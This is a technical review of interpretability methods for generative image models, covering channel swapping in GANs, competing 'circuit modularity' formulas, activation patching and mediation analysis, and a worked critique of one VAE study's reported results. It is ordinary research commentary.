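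To find candidate modules without labels, Besserve and colleagues compute an influence map for each channel, smooth it and mark the quarter of pixels with the highest values. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every map as a weighted sum of a few templates, and assign each channel to the template with the largest weight. They set the number of templates by hand.

Grouping channels by where they act in the image provably recovers the true modules in a simple one-layer model, provided that each module influences some pixels that no other module does. That condition is plausible for faces and backgrounds, but not for the colour and texture of the same wall, which affect the same pixels. The method puts factors that act in the same place into the same group.

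In a β-VAE trained on celebrity photographs, three groups of channels corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. Besserve and colleagues checked the stability of these groups by running the clustering twice on partly overlapping sets of channels. With three groups, more than 90% of the shared channels received the same assignment both times, and agreement dropped considerably with four. Swapping the face group from image B into image A transferred B's facial features and kept A's hair. But some channels had influence maps that covered several regions.

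The result carried over to DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN not optimised for disentanglement. In BEGAN, a GAN for sharper pictures of faces, swapping channels had a visible effect only when done in two successive layers. One of the three groups of channels transferred hair. The other two divided the face in less obvious ways. One covered the mouth, nose and outline of the eyes, and the other covered the eyelids and the shape of the face. The swaps reduced image quality only mildly, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance.

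Besserve and colleagues also mixed classes in BigGAN, a larger GAN trained on photographs of many kinds of object. Some hybrids of a rooster and an ostrich kept nearly the same bird against a different background. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear included a teddy bear in a tree, but also an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour. Several image classifiers disagreed about some of these hybrids, so the result of an automatic check of what a swap changed may depend on which classifier is used.

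A realistic hybrid is weak evidence of modularity by itself. Swapping channels that do nothing returns picture A, and swapping every channel in a layer of a purely sequential generator returns picture B, both without any loss of quality. A convincing test therefore also measures how much of the intended factor moved from B to A and how much else moved with it, then repeats the measurement with random groups of the same number of channels from the same layer. In BigGAN, part of A can still reach the output after a swap, because each block of layers also receives the random code and the class label directly, and skip connections carry information around the block.

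### Two formulas called circuit modularity

Swapping tests one group of channels at a time. Roy and his co-workers instead use a single number for a whole layer or code, but they have published two different formulas for it under the same name. Roy (2025), in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, changes K factors one at a time. For each factor, this gives a list Δa of the activation changes in all the units of a layer. The score compares these lists:

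M₂₀₂₅ = 1 − the average of |ρ(Δaᵢ, Δaⱼ)| over all pairs of factors,

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. If two factors change the same units in the same proportions, their lists correlate perfectly and the score is 0.

In March 2026, Roy and colleagues defined circuit modularity as

M₂₀₂₆ = 1 − the average of H_d / ln G over all latent dimensions,

where H_d is the entropy of dimension d's response shares and G is the number of factors or feature groups. This is simply the average of the entropy scores from the section on selectivity.

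The values below show how much the formulas' results differ for a code of ten units. They are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in either paper.

| Responses of the ten units | 2025 formula | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise, five factors | about 0.73 | about 0.15 |
| Five factors, two units each, equal responses | 0.75 | 1 |
| Two factors, five units each, equal responses | 0 | 1 |
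| Five factors, all with the same pattern of strong and weak units | 0 | 0 |

The 2026 formula uses the absolute size of each response in the noise row. The second and third rows both describe perfect separation, but the 2025 formula gives one almost the same score as noise and the other the lowest possible score.

Separate groups of units have negatively correlated responses. With five factors, each factor's list of responses contains two ones and eight zeros, so its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.16. Two lists never have a one in the same place, so their covariance is 0 − 0.2² = −0.04, and their correlation is −0.04/0.16 = −0.25. In general, the correlation between any two of K equal, separate groups is −1/(K − 1). With two factors this is −1, because each unit responds to exactly one of them. The formula uses absolute values, so it treats a correlation of −1 the same as a correlation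 of 1.

The average absolute correlation between two lists of independent noise is 0.27 for lists of ten numbers, 0.14 for lists of 32 and 0.07 for lists of 128. Noise therefore scores about 0.86 in a layer of 32 channels and 0.93 in a layer of 128, while five perfectly separate groups still score 0.75. Comparing scores between layers of different widths requires calculating a null baseline for each layer.

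The score also depends on the signs of the responses. It shouldn't, because the decoder can undo a sign flip in a latent dimension, so the flip changes nothing important. Suppose two factors have five units each, and two of the five responses in each group become negative. The correlation changes from −1 to −0.02, and the score rises from 0 to 0.98. Taking the absolute values of the responses before comparing them avoids this. Replacing the correlation with cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the mean, also solves the problem of negative correlations. With these two changes, both cases of perfect separation score 1, a shared pattern scores 0, and noise scores about 0.33 with ten units.

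The 2026 formula scores perfect separation correctly but has other faults. If all ten dimensions respond only to wall colour, each has an entropy score of 1 and so does the code, although nothing processes the other factors. The formula also gives passive dimensions the same weight as active ones. It measures the average selectivity of the latent dimensions using only their responses, so its result does not depend on how the earlier layers are organised. A study that used it to test whether monosemantic units go with modular circuits would therefore be comparing one measure of selectivity with another.

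### Meaningful and random feature groups

Roy and colleagues (2026) include a null baseline. They divided the inputs of each model into groups with a shared meaning, such as the columns of a census table that describe employment. They computed modularity for these groups, then randomly reassigned the inputs ten times per model, keeping the group sizes the same. Average modularity was 0.099 for the meaningful groups and 0.080 for the random ones.

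They take the gap as confirmation that the groups capture real structure, and report that it had the same sign in every dataset and architecture. This consistency suggests that the grouping makes some difference, but a very small one, since the random groups score about four fifths as high. With four groups, a dimension scores 0.099 if 49% of its response goes to one group and 17% to each of the others, and 0.080 if the first group's share is 47%.

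Unequal group sizes may be one reason the random groups don't score zero. Suppose half of the inputs belong to one group and a sixth to each of the other three, and every dimension responds to each group in proportion to its size. All ten dimensions then behave identically, but each has an entropy score of 0.10. Random reassignment is a better comparison than zero because it keeps the group sizes and so reproduces this effect.

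Both averages are also lower than the 0.15 that the formula gives for noise with five factors, and noise scores higher with three or four. The dimensions in these models evidently respond quite evenly to all groups. Weighting each dimension by its total response, as DCI disentanglement does, widens the gap somewhat, to 0.138 against 0.097.

These figures provide little evidence about image models, since only the 15 dSprites models used pictures. For these, Roy and colleagues grouped the pixels by the factor that affected each one most. An intervention on scale therefore shifts the values of the "scale pixels" rather than drawing a larger shape. Because position and scale change many of the same pixels, a dimension that follows one factor perfectly could still respond to several groups of pixels.

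### Activation patching and causal mediation

Finding out which parts of the encoder pass information about wall colour to dimension 7 requires intervening inside the encoder. One can do this with activation patching, which means running the network on one picture, replacing some of its activations with those from a second picture, and letting the later layers continue. The channel swap of Besserve and colleagues is activation patching in a generator, where one looks at the change in the picture. In an encoder, one looks at the change in the code instead.

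Causal mediation analysis uses the same operation to estimate how much of an effect passes through a given component. Suppose turning a red wall blue moves dimension 7 by 3. This is the total effect. One then processes the blue-wall picture again but freezes nine channels at the values they had for the red wall. If dimension 7 now moves by only 0.3, that is the remaining effect, and

mediation ratio = (total effect − remaining effect) / total effect = (3 − 0.3)/3 = 0.9.

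Roy and colleagues used this version in 2026. Roy's 2025 definition instead inserts only the component's blue-wall activations into the red-wall run. If this moves dimension 7 by 2.4, the nine channels alone produce 80% of the effect. Freezing tests whether the channels are necessary, and inserting tests whether they are sufficient. The two results can differ because later layers may combine the nine channels with others nonlinearly.

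Freezing a whole layer, however, gives a ratio of 1 in any network without parallel paths. Let h(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, and let g be all the later layers, so that the code is g(h(x)). If the layer is frozen at h(x), the code stays g(h(x)) whatever the new picture contains, so the remaining effect is zero. This would also happen in an untrained network with random weights, so a ratio of 1 for a whole layer is not evidence that the layer has any particular role in encoding wall colour.

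In the 2026 study, the ratios were near 1 for every factor group, layer, architecture and dataset. Roy and colleagues correctly attribute this to the sequential structure of their encoders. They suggest that the convolutional encoders in the earlier work avoided the problem because the spatial layout of the activations lets some information bypass the sequence. But a plain stack of convolutional layers has no bypass either, since freezing every channel at every position leaves the input to the later layers unchanged.

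This casts doubt on a result in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework*, the expanded version of the paper by Roy. For a β-VAE on dSprites, it reports mediation strengths for shape of 0.139 and 0.120 in the first two convolutional layers and 0.001 in the third, and concludes that the early layers encode most of the information. These can't be mediation ratios for whole layers. All three would have to be 1, even the third, because everything the latent code contains about shape has passed through that layer. The numbers may be averages over single channels or may be on another scale, but they are not evidence that shape is processed in the first two layers.

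Patching a whole layer has the same limitation. Replacing all the activations in any layer with those from a second picture always produces the second picture's code. Roy and colleagues try to isolate each layer's direct contribution by subtracting the effect of patching the next layer. In a sequential encoder, this difference is zero for every layer except the last, which is assigned the entire effect because the method sets the effect of patching after it to zero. The contributions add up to the total effect, but they do not show where the encoder separates the factors.

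Freezing a whole layer is more informative in networks with parallel paths. If freezing one layer of a U-Net removes 60% of an effect, the other 40% has reached the output by another route, such as a skip connection. In a sequential encoder, the useful tests freeze only part of a layer, such as the nine channels in the example.

### From a list of channels to a circuit

A claim about a circuit should first name its units and the connections between them. In models trained on a small artificial dataset, Roy found that channels 4, 12 and 23 of the first encoder layer mainly processed shape, while information about the background passed through channels 7 and 15. This finding is specific enough for others to check, but it covers only one layer. A circuit for shape would also include the later channels that receive output from channels 4, 12 and 23, and the connections from those later channels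 to the latent code.

Patching only what one channel sends to another tests the connection between them. For example, channel 5 in the second layer might receive first-layer channel 4's blue-wall activations, while every other second-layer channel still receives channel 4's red-wall activations. If dimension 7 changes, the connection from 4 to 5 carries wall colour. If it doesn't, both channels may still respond to wall colour, but without that connection being part of the circuit.

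The circuit should also be faithful, which in circuits research means that it reproduces the full network's behaviour by itself. (Besserve and colleagues use "faithful" for changes that lead to pictures the model could have generated.) To test this for wall colour, one can run the encoder on an image of a room while replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from other, randomly chosen rooms. If the circuit is faithful, dimension 7 should still follow the original room's wall colour. Setting the other channels to zero is a less reliable test, because the later layers may never have received so many zeros in training.

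Suppose the circuit alone reproduces 90% of the movement in dimension 7. That would be impressive if random circuits reproduced only 30%, but not 85%. The random circuits should match the real one in the number of channels per layer, the number of connections and the typical strength of activation, since very active channels tend to affect every output. There are also about 28 million ways to choose nine channels out of 32, so the best set will look good partly by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the circuit using one set of pictures and test it on another.

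Separate circuits need a comparison with chance too. Two random sets of nine channels in a layer of 32 have 2.5 channels in common on average, and in about 3% of cases they have none. If the circuits for wall colour and object size share two channels, that is roughly what one would expect from random choices. A better test is to freeze each circuit in turn and measure the effect on both factors. Clear separation in the room model might look like this:

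| Channels frozen | Wall-colour effect removed | Object-size effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-colour circuit | 90% | 5% |
| Object-size circuit | 8% | 85% |
| Matched random channels | 30% | 28% |

If freezing the wall-colour circuit also removed 50% of the object-size effect, the two factors would share much of their processing.

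## Whether single-factor units and separate circuits imply each other

Single-factor dimensions do not in general imply separate channels, or vice versa. For example, if dimension 7 of the room model responds only to wall colour, it does not follow that wall colour has its own channels.

### Single-factor dimensions from shared channels

Suppose the last encoder layer before the code has two channels, h₁ = a + s and h₂ = a − s, where a is wall colour and s is object size. The linear layer that produces the code can compute (h₁ + h₂)/2 = a and (h₁ − h₂)/2 = s. Each latent dimension then responds to exactly one factor, but freezing either channel halves each dimension's response to its factor.

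When a decoder with Gaussian initial weights is trained on a fixed code by plain gradient descent, its circuits don't depend on whether the code's axes line up with single factors. If we rotate the code, we can rotate the first layer's weights to match, and every later activation stays the same. Gradient descent preserves this match at every step, and the Gaussian initial weights are equally probable before and after the rotation. The decoder is therefore just as likely to develop separate circuits from a code that mixes wall colour with object size as from one that separates them. The same holds for the channels of an encoder that learns to output the factors, if its last layer is linear and the loss is squared error. Any link between units and circuits has to come from something that treats the axes differently from other directions. Possible sources include the separate noise levels in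 a VAE and the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update individually.

The layer-by-layer results of Roy and colleagues are consistent with this. On 3DShapes, the correlation-based modularity of the latent layer ranged from 0.160 to 0.802 across the five architectures with continuous codes. It was near zero in the convolutional layers of every encoder and decoder, except that several models had values of 0.08 to 0.16 in one decoder layer. On dSprites, the mediation strengths of the five factors differed by less than 0.01 within each encoder layer. Roy and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers extract features for all factors alike, and that the factors separate only in the linear step that produces the code.

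That may be right, but the evidence is weak. A mediation strength for a whole layer can't show whether two factors use the same channels within it. A modularity near zero does show that the channels change in nearly the same proportions whichever factor changes, since noise would score about 0.86 in a layer of 32 channels. But one very active channel can produce such a score. Suppose that channel changes by 100 when wall colour changes and by 80 when object size changes, while 15 of the other channels change by 2 only with wall colour and the remaining 16 change by 2 only with object size. The correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.99, so the layer scores 0.01 even though 31 of its 32 channels are perfectly selective. Dividing each channel's changes by its usual spread would reduce this problem.

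The exception, decoder_conv_2, may not be a hidden layer. If the layers are numbered from 0, as in the encoder, it outputs the picture, and its score describes differences between pixels or colour channels.

### Why a decoder has to combine factors

To draw a coloured object, a decoder has to set each pixel according to both shape and colour. Let m be 1 for a pixel inside the object and 0 for one outside, and let c be the object's brightness. On a black background, the pixel should equal m × c. If one circuit handled shape, another handled brightness and the decoder merely added their outputs, the best it could do with two equally common brightness levels would be:

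| Pixel | Object brightness | Correct value | Best sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Inside | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Outside | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Outside | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Every value is wrong by 0.2, and a bright object brightens the background. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, c + m − 1) gets all four values right, but it depends on both factors. The decoders of Roy and colleagues end in a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and can do the same job. The shape circuit only needs to supply a large negative number outside the object, so that adding the brightness has no visible effect there. The two circuits could then stay separate until the final step, but the training objective doesn't require this.

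Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested decoders on an even simpler picture, a single blurred bump at position (x, y). They fed x and y to the decoder through separate inputs, so each input unit was single-factor. The training pictures included every value of x and every value of y, but no bumps in a central region. When given coordinates in that region, the decoders usually produced several bumps, overlaying training pictures that each shared one coordinate with the target.

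To follow the mixing from layer to layer, Liang and colleagues computed

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|),

where g_xy is the dot product of the changes that x and y cause in a layer's activations, and g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of those changes. The score fell with depth. It does not measure separate circuits, however, because it ignores rotation. Two units that compute x + y and x − y get a perfect 1, although each mixes both coordinates. (The lowest possible score is 0.5.)

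Individual neurons are more informative. In a network that did generalise to new positions, example neurons in the first layer responded along stripes, so each followed one coordinate regardless of the other. Example neurons three layers later responded only to particular combinations of x and y. A bump is where a vertical and a horizontal stripe cross, so a decoder that draws bumps well needs units that combine the two coordinates.

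Even the early layers kept x and y apart only with special measures. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues gave each coordinate its own set of two-dimensional maps and penalised complicated maps. In another, they added pictures of single stripes to the training data. The number of pictures needed for 90% accuracy then grew in proportion to the picture's width N, whereas with bumps alone it grew roughly as N³. They have not tried these methods on the standard disentanglement datasets.

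*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) points out that failed reconstructions in earlier experiments of this kind are poor evidence about the code, because the encoder may have represented the new combinations correctly. This objection doesn't apply to Liang and colleagues, who supplied the correct code themselves. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) recounts another explanation for the earlier failures, that models with disentangled codes did not divide images into their parts.

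A decoder's structure can also improve the units without giving each factor its own circuit. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) copies the whole latent code to every position in the image, adds two channels for the position's coordinates, and applies convolutional layers. It reports much better representations in several kinds of VAE. But because every position receives every latent dimension, the design itself does not separate the factors.

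### High modularity without single-factor units

Separate circuits do not imply single-factor units, because a linear layer can mix the outputs of separate channels. If one group of channels carries only wall colour (a) and another only object size (s), the code can still consist of a + s and s − a, each of which depends on both factors.

Modularity scores can mislead even within a single layer. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s whose columns are orthogonal. Removing the constant column from an 8 × 8 Hadamard matrix leaves a response matrix for eight units and seven factors:

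| Unit | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 5 | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 8 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |

Each factor raises four units by 1 and lowers the other four by 1. Its column therefore averages zero, and any two columns are uncorrelated. The correlation-based modularity is 1, the highest possible score. But every unit responds equally strongly to all seven factors, so every entropy score is 0, as is the entropy-based modularity that Roy and colleagues used in 2026.

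The code loses no information. To recover a factor, a decoder can multiply each unit by the factor's sign in that unit, add the results and divide by 8. Every factor then depends on all eight units, so freezing any unit affects all seven factors. The correlation formula can therefore give a perfect score to a layer with no separate circuits. With absolute responses and cosine similarity, the score would be 0.

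### DIP-VAE-II on CelebA

Real models can also combine high modularity with low disentanglement. On CelebA, the DIP-VAE-II models of Roy and colleagues had the highest latent-layer modularity of all the architectures, 0.676, but a DCI disentanglement of only 0.073. The ordinary VAE had a modularity of 0.241 and a disentanglement of 0.099. Roy and colleagues suggest that each separate circuit may encode a mixture of correlated attributes, and they give "Male" and "No_Beard" as an example of strongly dependent labels.

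Dimensions that mix attributes can produce such a modularity score. Suppose the ten attributes form five correlated pairs, and each pair has its own two of the ten dimensions, which respond equally to both attributes in the pair and only to those. The two attributes in a pair then have identical lists of responses, while lists from different pairs correlate at −0.25. The modularity is 0.67, almost the same as the reported value.

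But these mixtures are too narrow to explain the DCI. A dimension that responds equally to two of ten attributes has an entropy score of 0.70, while a score of 0.073 corresponds to responding equally to about 8.5. Noise is a simpler explanation. It scores about 0.73 with ten units and is hard to rule out in photographs, where nobody can change one attribute alone.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* supports the idea of mixtures with results on artificial data. When object size and viewing angle were correlated, the models encoded both in the same two latent dimensions. They still placed combinations absent from the training data at sensible points in those dimensions, and the decoder could generate images of them. Mixed units therefore don't prevent a model from representing two factors separately.

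### Modularity and DCI across five architectures

If modular latent layers tended to have single-factor dimensions, more modular architectures should also have higher DCI scores. Roy and colleagues don't report this correlation, but one can calculate it from their published averages for the five architectures with continuous codes. MPI3D is missing because dead dimensions made many of its DCI values infinite.

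| Dataset | Correlation, five architectures | Without DIP-VAE-II |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| 3DShapes | +0.39 | −0.85 |
| CelebA | −0.35 | +0.56 |
| SmallNORB | −0.24 | +0.87 |

Leaving out one architecture reverses the sign of the correlation on three of the four datasets. On 3DShapes, that architecture's DCI comes from only two seeds. On SmallNORB, its modularity is 0.026 in the tables but 0.001 in the text. Using the smaller number would change the correlation from −0.24 to +0.90.

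With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The approximate 95% interval is −0.98 to +0.43 for dSprites and −0.75 to +0.95 for 3DShapes. Combining all four datasets gives a correlation of about −0.28, with an interval of −0.75 to +0.39. These results do not support a strong positive link, but they are compatible with a moderate positive or negative one. Roy and colleagues trained 15 such models per dataset, so correlating the individual runs would give a more precise estimate.

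Even a precise correlation would not test circuits, because both scores describe the latent layer. The modularity scores have a more serious problem. When Roy and colleagues raised β from 1 to 16 on dSprites, using one seed per setting, DCI rose from 0.094 to 0.573 while modularity fell from 0.042 to 0.001. A modularity of 0.001 means that the responses to different factors have an average absolute correlation of 0.999, so all five factors produce nearly the same pattern of response, apart from sign. A code with one dimension per factor and five silent dimensions would have correlations of −0.11 and a modularity of 0.89. Either the DCI overstates how well this model separates the factors, or the interventions did not change one factor at a time.

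### Evidence that circuits and units are connected

The best argument for a connection is that circuits can explain why a unit is polysemantic. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the hypothesis that a polysemantic neuron is a node shared by several circuits. Their method splits such a neuron into "virtual" neurons:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
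2. For each image, estimate how much every unit in the layer below contributes, by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of the neuron with respect to it.
3. Sort the resulting lists of contributions into clusters, usually two. Each cluster becomes a virtual neuron, and any new image goes to the nearest one.

In classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, splitting neurons this way separated printed letters from orcas in one neuron and hairy dogs from mazes in another. The resulting image sets were more coherent, as measured by CLIP similarity, than those produced by clustering the neurons' activations. Splitting substantially helped a few hundred of one network's 2,048 neurons, and many of the others already looked fairly monosemantic.

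This is good evidence that a neuron's different meanings can have different inputs. It also provides examples of distinguishable circuits that end in a mixed unit, so it counts against inferring single-factor units from separate circuits. But inputs can differ without the circuits being separate. If three channels contribute 5, 4 and 1 to one meaning and 5, 1 and 4 to the other, clustering can distinguish the two meanings even though they share 70% of their input.

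Dreyer and colleagues assume that each pure feature has its own circuit, look only one layer down, and don't freeze any channels to check the result. CLIP is also an imperfect measure, since it separated dogs from toy windmills for a neuron that apparently responded to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears.

Another argument is that changing a network's wiring can improve its units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction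 loss. Many neurons in the sparse circuits matched simple concepts. One activated at opening quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. Removing these circuits severely impaired performance.

Sparse weights therefore seem to produce both smaller circuits and clearer units, but the two effects may be independent. Gao and colleagues also forced three quarters of the activations to zero, which alone could make units more selective. Some of the neurons they examined were not monosemantic outside the task. Small circuits can also overlap. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

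Specialised units may also make circuits easier to find. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built circuits for image classifiers, once from ordinary neurons and once from the features of sparse autoencoders. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's output that a circuit reproduces, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Model | Neuron circuits | Feature circuits |
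|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

Random circuits reached only 25% to 30%, so the choice of features mattered. But few SAE features are active at once, so a small circuit can include most of the active ones whether or not each has a single meaning. Repeating the comparison with a random-decoder SAE would show how much of the advantage comes from sparsity. None of these three studies involved an image generator.

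### When the link is true by definition, and how to test it

Some definitions guarantee a link between single-factor units and separate circuits. The entropy-based modularity of Roy and colleagues equals 1 exactly when every latent dimension responds to a single group of inputs. Defining a factor's circuit as the set of units that respond only to that factor also guarantees the link. PURE assumes the link, because it counts each cluster of inputs as one feature.

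To test whether either property implies the other, a study has to measure them separately and change one at a time. It could measure the units with entropy scores and the circuits with the freezing test, using matched random channels.

To test whether single-factor units promote separate circuits, one could vary the units by training two sets of VAEs with labels. An extra penalty would tie each latent dimension to one factor in the first set, and tie the dimensions to a 45-degree rotation of the same factors in the second. The labels would then provide the same information to both sets, but the second set's units would be mixed. If single-factor units promote separate circuits, freezing the wall-colour circuit should damage object size less in the first set. If freezing it removes half of the object-size effect in both sets, single-factor units don't promote separate circuits.

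To change the circuits, one could divide the encoder's channels into groups and penalise connections between them. One would first check that the groups processed different factors, since Béna and Goodman's networks often failed to specialise. One would then measure whether the latent dimensions had become more selective without any labels.

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the two measures with 80% probability takes about 29 runs, so three seeds would be far too few. The models should also have similar reconstruction errors, because a model that doesn't represent object size has no object-size circuit for the wall-colour circuit to overlap with.

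## Checking one VAE study step by step

In a May 2025 paper, Roy claimed that interventions on a VAE could isolate its circuits and distinguish its monosemantic units from its polysemantic ones. He and several co-authors later expanded the paper, keeping the same kinds of intervention and most of the terminology. But the two versions differ on how many units are monosemantic, which layers are modular, and whether disentangled codes have stronger or weaker effects on the image. Both versions report enough numbers to check several of these results by hand.

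### What the two editions did

The first edition compares an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a FactorVAE on two datasets, one of them artificial. The later edition adds β-TC-VAE, DIP-VAE-II and VQ-VAE, and uses five datasets: dSprites, 3DShapes, CelebA, MPI3D (colour images with seven factors) and SmallNORB (greyscale images with five factors, including lighting). Training each model on each dataset with three random seeds gives 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 runs. All the models except VQ-VAE share one design, with three convolutional layers and a linear layer that outputs ten latent dimensions.

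Much of this is good practice. The study intervenes on one named factor at a time and records what happens inside the network, which most disentanglement studies don't do. It also repeats each run, which mattered because the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 over three seeds. A single run could have made the model look mediocre or excellent. The later edition also reports that its count of monosemantic units conflicts with the earlier edition's.

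β-TC-VAE, one of the six architectures, duplicates the ordinary VAE. It splits the KL term into three parts so that each can have its own weight, but the later edition sets all three weights to 1. The parts then add up to the ordinary KL term, so the training objective is the same as the ordinary VAE's. Their results also match closely. On dSprites the average causal effect strength (CES) was 8.234 for β-TC-VAE and 8.231 for the ordinary VAE, and on SmallNORB both had a disentanglement of 0.268. The later edition still names β-TC-VAE the best model for SmallNORB and attributes this to its decomposed KL term.

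Any difference between the two duplicate models must come from chance. Their latent modularity was 0.132 and 0.090 on dSprites, 0.464 and 0.392 on 3DShapes, and 0.241 and 0.167 on CelebA. A gap of 0.07 between two other architectures is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

### A polysemanticity score that runs backwards

Roy reports that 27.4% of units were monosemantic in the ordinary VAE, 43.6% in the β-VAE and 58.7% in FactorVAE. The first edition describes its polysemanticity score as rising when a unit responds to more factors. But the printed formula, K · Σ pₖ² for K factors and response shares pₖ, is the same as the concentration score, which rises when a unit responds to fewer factors. It ranges from a minimum of 1 for a unit that responds equally to every factor to K for a unit that responds to only one.

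The first edition's scores run from 0.493 to 0.837, so the software must have computed something else. Several related formulas give values in that range, but a given score means different things under different formulas. The table covers a hypothetical case with five factors, in which a unit splits the rest of its response equally among the other four.

| Possible formula | Share of the strongest factor at a score of 0.493 | Share of the strongest factor at a score of 0.837 |
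|---|---|---|
| Σ pₖ² | 68% | 91% |
| H / ln K, where H is the entropy of the shares | 79% | 53% |
| 1 / (K · Σ pₖ²) | 61% | 38% |

A unit with a score of 0.837 is close to monosemantic under the first formula but badly mixed under the third. The second and third formulas match the paper's description because their scores rise as a unit responds to more factors, so the percentages may well have the right direction. But anyone who reimplemented the printed formula and treated low-scoring units as monosemantic would select the most mixed units in the network.

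### Percentages that ten dimensions cannot give

If the percentages refer to latent dimensions, it is hard to see where they came from. A model with ten dimensions can have 20% or 30% monosemantic dimensions, but not 27.4%. Getting that figure requires at least 62 dimensions, 17 of them monosemantic. With ten dimensions per run, that means pooling at least 19 runs of the ordinary VAE, with 52 of the 190 dimensions monosemantic.

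The percentages more probably include hidden neurons or channels. The later edition supports this reading, since it describes the earlier measure as based on how each neuron's activation changes. If so, the 58.7% figure may be very weak evidence about the ten numbers that a FactorVAE user would adjust.

The disentanglement scores in the first edition are also hard to reconcile with so many monosemantic latent dimensions. FactorVAE scored 0.084. Suppose this is DCI disentanglement with all dimensions weighted equally. Even if the other 41.3% of dimensions scored zero, the monosemantic ones would average only 0.084/0.587 = 0.14. With five factors, a dimension scores 0.14 if half of its response goes to one factor and an eighth to each of the others, and few people would call such a dimension monosemantic.

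The two measures also rank the models differently. The β-VAE had a higher share of monosemantic units than the ordinary VAE (43.6% against 27.4%) but a lower disentanglement score (0.051 against 0.064). This is possible if the measures cover different units, but then neither can be used in place of the other.

The percentages also lack a null baseline. Hidden channels with ReLU activations can output zero for most images, and a channel that few images activate may look selective by chance. Applying the same rule to an untrained network with the same layers would show how many monosemantic units to expect without learning. If 25% of the untrained network's units met the rule, the ordinary VAE's 27.4% would be unremarkable, but FactorVAE's 58.7% would still be interesting.

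### How every unit became monosemantic

The later edition reports polysemanticity scores of about 1.000 for all architectures on all datasets and concludes that 100% of the units are monosemantic. But under the formula printed in the first edition, a score of 1 means that a unit responds equally to every factor, so the correct conclusion would be that no unit is monosemantic.

The score equals 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the unit's responses divided by their average. A score printed as 1.000 must be below 1.0005, so the responses to the different factors can vary by no more than about 2% of their average. No ordinary trained network would respond so evenly to position, scale and shape in all of its units.

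The way the later edition computed the responses may explain this. It replaced changes in activation with CES. CES doesn't record which factor changed in the picture, so a dimension's CES has no distribution across factors, although the edition describes its new score as measuring one. Roy and colleagues similarly prove in their 2026 follow-up that CES does not depend on how the inputs are divided into groups, because the groups do not appear in its formula.

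A formula that takes one response per factor needs K numbers, but CES gives each dimension only one. If the software enters that value K times, every share is 1/K and the score is K · K · (1/K²) = 1, whatever the CES is and however many factors there are. This would explain why dSprites with five factors and CelebA with ten give the same result, as do models with good and bad disentanglement. The explanation doesn't depend much on the formula, because H / ln K and 1 / (K · Σ pₖ²) also equal 1 when the responses are equal.

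This is an inference from the printed results. The later edition links to public code, so a reader could easily check the inference by finding the array that the code passes to the polysemanticity score and seeing whether its entries for the same dimension differ between factors.

The later edition's other results rule out another possible reading, that it switched to a score such as Σ pₖ², where 1 does mean a response to one factor. Under that reading, every dimension of every model would be perfectly selective. A code made only of such dimensions should have a DCI disentanglement close to 1 on dSprites, but the ordinary VAE scored 0.100. On 3DShapes, the later edition shows pictures in which several factors change when one dimension of the ordinary VAE moves, and rightly presents them as a sign of entanglement.

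The later edition gives a different explanation for the conflict with the earlier percentages, which is that CES measures effects on the output, whereas changes in activation also capture correlations that are not causal. A neuron's response to a factor does differ from its control over the output, but if an experimenter changes only that factor in the picture and the neuron's activation changes as a result, that is a causal effect too. Switching from measuring response to measuring control would also be unlikely to make every unit in 90 models selective.

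### The "modularity paradox"

In the first edition, Roy also reports that the model with the best disentanglement did not have the most modular latent layer, and calls this a modularity paradox. To resolve it, Roy multiplies each model's modularity by its CES and reports a correlation of 0.94 between the product and disentanglement.

The three rows printed in the paper don't give that result. Recomputing the correlation from them gives about −0.03. CES alone gives about 0.99, as one can check from these averages:

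| Model | Disentanglement | CES |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.084 | 4.59 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.064 | 3.99 |
| β-VAE | 0.051 | 3.43 |

Multiplying by modularity therefore removes an almost perfect correlation rather than producing one. The 0.94 may come from individual runs or from a formula other than the printed one, but the printed averages do not support it.

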